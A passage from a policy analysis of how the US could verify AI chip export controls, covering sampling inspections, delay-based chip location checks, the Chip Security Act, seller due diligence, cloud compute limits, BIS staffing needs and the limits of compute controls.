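|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 95% | 299 |
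| 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |

Sampling is less reassuring for a government that worries about a particular number of chips. If 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek reported using to train V3, disappeared from a register of a million, inspectors making 300 checks would miss the loss more than half the time. They would need about 1,460 checks for a 95 percent chance of noticing. As the world's stock of chips grows, a cluster of that size becomes a smaller share of it and harder to find by sampling.

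The calculation also assumes that the register is complete. Suppose a million chips are abroad but the register lists only 900,000, of which 9,000 are missing. If half of the 100,000 unlisted chips are in China, inspectors will probably discover that some of the 9,000 are missing but will never discover the 50,000 unlisted ones in China. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made a similar mistake in Iraq before 1991, when it relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme.

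Few factories can make advanced chips, so officials could register new chips where they are made. Existing chips are harder to register. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a "census" of them, starting from the makers' records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put the number of high-performance AI chips worldwide in the low millions, which would fit in a small database. The difficulty would be getting small resellers in other countries to report what they bought and sold.

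The agency also has to choose each chip in the sample at random. Three hundred chips chosen this way might be in 200 different buildings, and a busy agency would be tempted to visit ten buildings and check 30 chips in each. If all the missing chips came from one building in every hundred, an agency that visited ten buildings would have only about a 10 percent chance of visiting one with missing chips.

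Random return requests would avoid the travel. BIS would name a chip and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to the nearest American embassy or consulate, too little time to fetch it quietly from another country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that owners could cope, because they already replace faulty chips. Staff at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of a fleet of 1,056 processors a year. Embassies would need secure storage and people who could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number.

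Finally, inspectors have to get in. If 20 of the 300 owners refuse and BIS drops them from the sample, smugglers will learn to refuse. BIS would have to count each refusal as a missing chip. That would be easier in Malaysia than in mainland China, where the government decides whether an officer may visit.

IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, at a cost of about $2.5 million a year. This depends on visiting large sites more often. If inspectors chose sites in proportion to the chips they held, a site with 7,000 of the million chips would have about a 95 percent chance of a visit in six months, but a site with 1,000 would have only 34 percent.

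The estimate is about $3,000 an inspection, which is plausible for comparing serial numbers but probably not for going through a data centre's customer records as well. It also implies 1,680 inspections a year for two million chips, nearly as many as the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS made for all goods in fiscal 2025. IAPS therefore wants exporters to pay private auditors for the inspections, so that the number of auditors grows with the market. BIS would first have to set up a system to accredit the auditors, and it would have to re-inspect some of their sites, because an auditor paid by an exporter has a reason to find nothing wrong.

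### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification would let officials check many chips without visiting them. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that lets them prove their identity. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server times the exchange.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres between the chip and the server. If a server in Singapore gets a correct reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip might be far away or on a slow network.

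When officials locate a chip by timing its replies to landmark servers, its owner can easily hide its location by slowing the replies, but making a distant chip seem nearby is hard. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes three main kinds of attack, on response times, on landmark servers and on the chips themselves. Private fibre connections can speed up replies, making a chip seem closer than it is if officials have assumed ordinary internet delays. Hackers could corrupt a landmark's clock. The worst attack would be to extract a chip's key and load it onto a device in Singapore, which would answer while the real chip ran in Shanghai. The defences are many well-protected landmarks and keys that owners cannot read.

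The method is precise enough for most of the countries that matter. *GeoFINDR* (2025), which locates rented cloud machines by delay, reports an average error of about 23 kilometres. An older method it cites had a median error of 166 kilometres, and one estimate in ten was off by more than 626 kilometres. Even an error of 626 kilometres would not make a machine in Johor appear to be in Shanghai, but it could matter in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border.

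Verifying the location of AI chips would cost little. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives a higher estimate of up to $1 million for the chips' built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The highest annual figure is about 5 percent of BIS's 2026 budget, and chip makers could pay it.

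The main weakness of location verification is that a smuggler can keep a chip off the internet. Chips in a warehouse or on a ship cannot respond either. Officials can interpret a missing response only if they know which chips should be responding, so they need a register. Many unresponsive chips will also have innocent owners. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, about 4,500 of every million chips would fail in a year, or 12 a day. Investigating each one would add work to a scheme meant to save staff. To avoid this, owners would have to report failures, and BIS would have to check only a sample of those reports.

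### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Secretary require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that the Senate would probably attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had still not passed it in early December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

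The Act may require less tracking than its supporters suggest. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted periodic site audits, certifications by American companies that all their chips were accounted for, or the signal-delay method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the same three options in November's version. If the Commerce Secretary accepted certifications, a company could comply without any chip sending a signal, and BIS would again be relying on the seller's word.

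The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The public evidence is better, since researchers have built a simple prototype for Nvidia's H100 and Nvidia has said it is developing a version that measures delays to its own servers. Infeasibility is therefore a weak objection, at least for recent chips, although nobody has tested such a scheme against a determined government.

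Nvidia has also objected that governments should not put "kill switches" or spyware in chips. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill rules out requiring features that hinder a chip's operation. A timed reply shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. The objection would be stronger against the stricter bill that Foster plans for 2027, which would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and prevent them from connecting without one.

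### What sellers should know about buyers

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, some to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some through distributors that supply many small resellers. Under current rules, a seller is liable for what a reseller does later only if the seller had "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Under BIS guidance, a seller that sees warning signs must ask questions.

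*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would turn this into a list of tasks for high-risk sales. The seller would record the buyer's registration number, owners, directors, intended use and the addresses where the chips will run, check these details against the government's lists, and file a signed form. BIS could then automatically compare the forms with export filings and flag every large customer without one. This would take few officials, because proving that a form is missing is much easier than proving what a seller knew. The foundry rules are a precedent, since they already require quarterly reports to BIS on certain chip designers.

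The checks would cost sellers money and would catch careless buyers more often than skilled ones. A well-funded smuggler can create a company with a plausible business and clean owners. If sellers must check only buyers of, say, 500 or more chips a year, ten front companies can each order 499. The checks also end with the sale, so they would not detect an honest buyer reselling its servers six months later.

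In the Super Micro case, a co-founder allegedly got compliance holds lifted. Besides requiring sellers to report holds to BIS, a rule could keep each hold in place until an accredited auditor agreed to release it, which would make it harder for an executive with a sales target to overrule the seller's compliance staff. The rule could also automatically stop new sales to the buyer, so that pausing them would no longer depend on an official deciding to act.

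### What cloud providers can count

To stay within the November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese companies, a provider has to know each customer's ultimate parent and add up the chips it supplies to all of that parent's companies. Officials can compare the total with bills, electricity use and logs of which customer had which machines.

TPP is a measure of speed, and the total work done also depends on time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would have providers calculate it as

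total operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s, with a combined peak of roughly 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. A Chinese company that rented slightly fewer for a year and ran them at half their peak speed would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations without triggering the requirement. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The limit therefore forces a developer to train slowly, which is a real handicap, but doesn't prevent it from training a large model.

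Reports of total work, filed twice a year, would expose such a customer if all its chips were with one provider, but a customer that rented 700 chips from each of three providers would look small to all of them. The paper suggests that providers share information about suspicious customers, as banks do. This needs a common way to identify companies, and it brings back the problem of front companies with hidden owners. Providers would also have to reveal who their customers are and how much they use, which competitors would like to know. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting a register to chips or volumes in which individuals have little privacy interest, and the same approach would work here. A provider could report only customers that rent more than, say, 100 chips.

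### Staff for the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now has to license sales of advanced chips to five more countries, in addition to the more than 20 under arms embargoes that Johnson counts. It also has to find data centres anywhere in the world that supply too much computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction, so BIS will have to carry out a rule that other officials designed.

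If two million H100-class chips are outside the United States, they could fill at most about 2,600 data centres big enough to exceed the limit. The actual number is uncertain, but 500 is a more reasonable guess because large operators keep tens of thousands of chips in one place. The other volumes below are also guesses, and we assume each person works 220 days a year.

| Task | Yearly volume | Days of work each | Full-time staff |
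|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for the five countries | 1,000 applications | 5 | 23 |
| Licences for data centres with Chinese customers | 100 applications | 20 | 9 |
| Visits to data centres, two people for a week | 500 visits | 10 | 23 |
| Monthly reports on sales to exempt American companies | 1,200 reports | 0.5 | 3 |

On these guesses, the rule needs about 58 people. The visits alone would occupy 23 of the 25 officials BIS has abroad, and those officials also check goods bound for Russia, Iran and everywhere else. BIS could manage with the 65 officials in the 2027 request.

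Licensing is the tighter constraint. Processing the two kinds of application would take 32 people, about 15 percent of the licensing division's 218 posts, but most of the new money in the 2027 request is for enforcement. Problems could start within weeks. Applications took an average of 62 days in 2025. At that rate, a data centre that already serves Chinese customers would have to apply by 17 December, four weeks after the rule took effect, to get its licence by the February deadline.

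BIS could shift some of this work to other governments. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing, so Malaysia has a reason to police its own data centres. Making this threat takes BIS almost no effort, but carrying it out would still require evidence that a country was tolerating evasion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for the five it already singles out.

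The EU gave its AI Office a narrower task, supervising general-purpose AI models. In 2024 the European Commission planned a staff of about 140, who also work on research, innovation and policy. Companies must tell the Commission when they train a model above the 10^25 threshold, so the Office starts with a short list of large companies. If there are 20 of them, it has up to seven people for each. BIS's 58 people would each have about nine data centres, and the operators of the most important ones have strong reasons not to report themselves. The Office may well need the higher ratio, because judging whether a model is dangerous takes more specialised work than checking who rents a server. But its short list exists because of how the law is written, and BIS has no such list for data centres abroad.

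### Lost sales

Every check gives foreign buyers a reason to consider another supplier. Singapore's government is studying the November rule, and Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warns that the crackdown could end South-East Asia's data centre boom. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* suggests that compulsory tracking could hurt Nvidia's prospects in China, where officials had already reacted badly to suspicions of tracking hardware. If buyers switch to Huawei, no American register will cover their new chips.

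Supporters of verification answer that it would let the United States sell more chips abroad. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that a blanket ban has to cover every country suspected of helping smugglers, which weakens American firms, and proposes attaching conditions to sales instead. The CAIS Action Fund says that location checks would allow more exports and let BIS concentrate its limited resources on smuggling.

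The argument is strongest for countries such as Malaysia, where most buyers are probably honest and the alternative is a two-month wait for a licence. BIS could exempt a buyer from the country licence if its chips responded to location checks and it accepted random inspections. IAPS suggests introducing audits through such an exception. If this eliminated half of the 1,000 applications, BIS would free 11 or 12 licensing officers, enough to review failed checks and chips that did not respond. Honest buyers would have good reason to volunteer, and BIS could look more closely at buyers who preferred to wait for a licence. The argument is weaker for China, where buyers may regard any American check as spying and the government can refuse inspections.

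### Compute that escapes the count

All four designs work best when dangerous AI development needs thousands of chips in one place. Developers can already divide some work among unlinked sites, and the November rule does not add those sites' computing power together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This separation may be ordinary compliance, but a customer trying to stay under the limit would want it too.

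Some of the most worrying uses of AI need little computing power. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concedes that work on weapons of mass destruction may not take an exceptional amount, so a determined group might get enough from domestic or smuggled chips. Compute controls are a poor defence against such a group, no matter how many inspectors BIS employs.

Better training methods also make any fixed limit less strict over time. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year. After three years, a customer just under the 12 million TPP limit could train a model that would take 96 million TPP today. To keep the limit as strict as it is now, BIS would have to lower it to 1.5 million TPP, which is about 95 H100s, or 12 standard servers. Many universities and ordinary companies rent that much, so providers would have to investigate far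 more customers, and the 500 data centres in the staffing estimate could become thousands.
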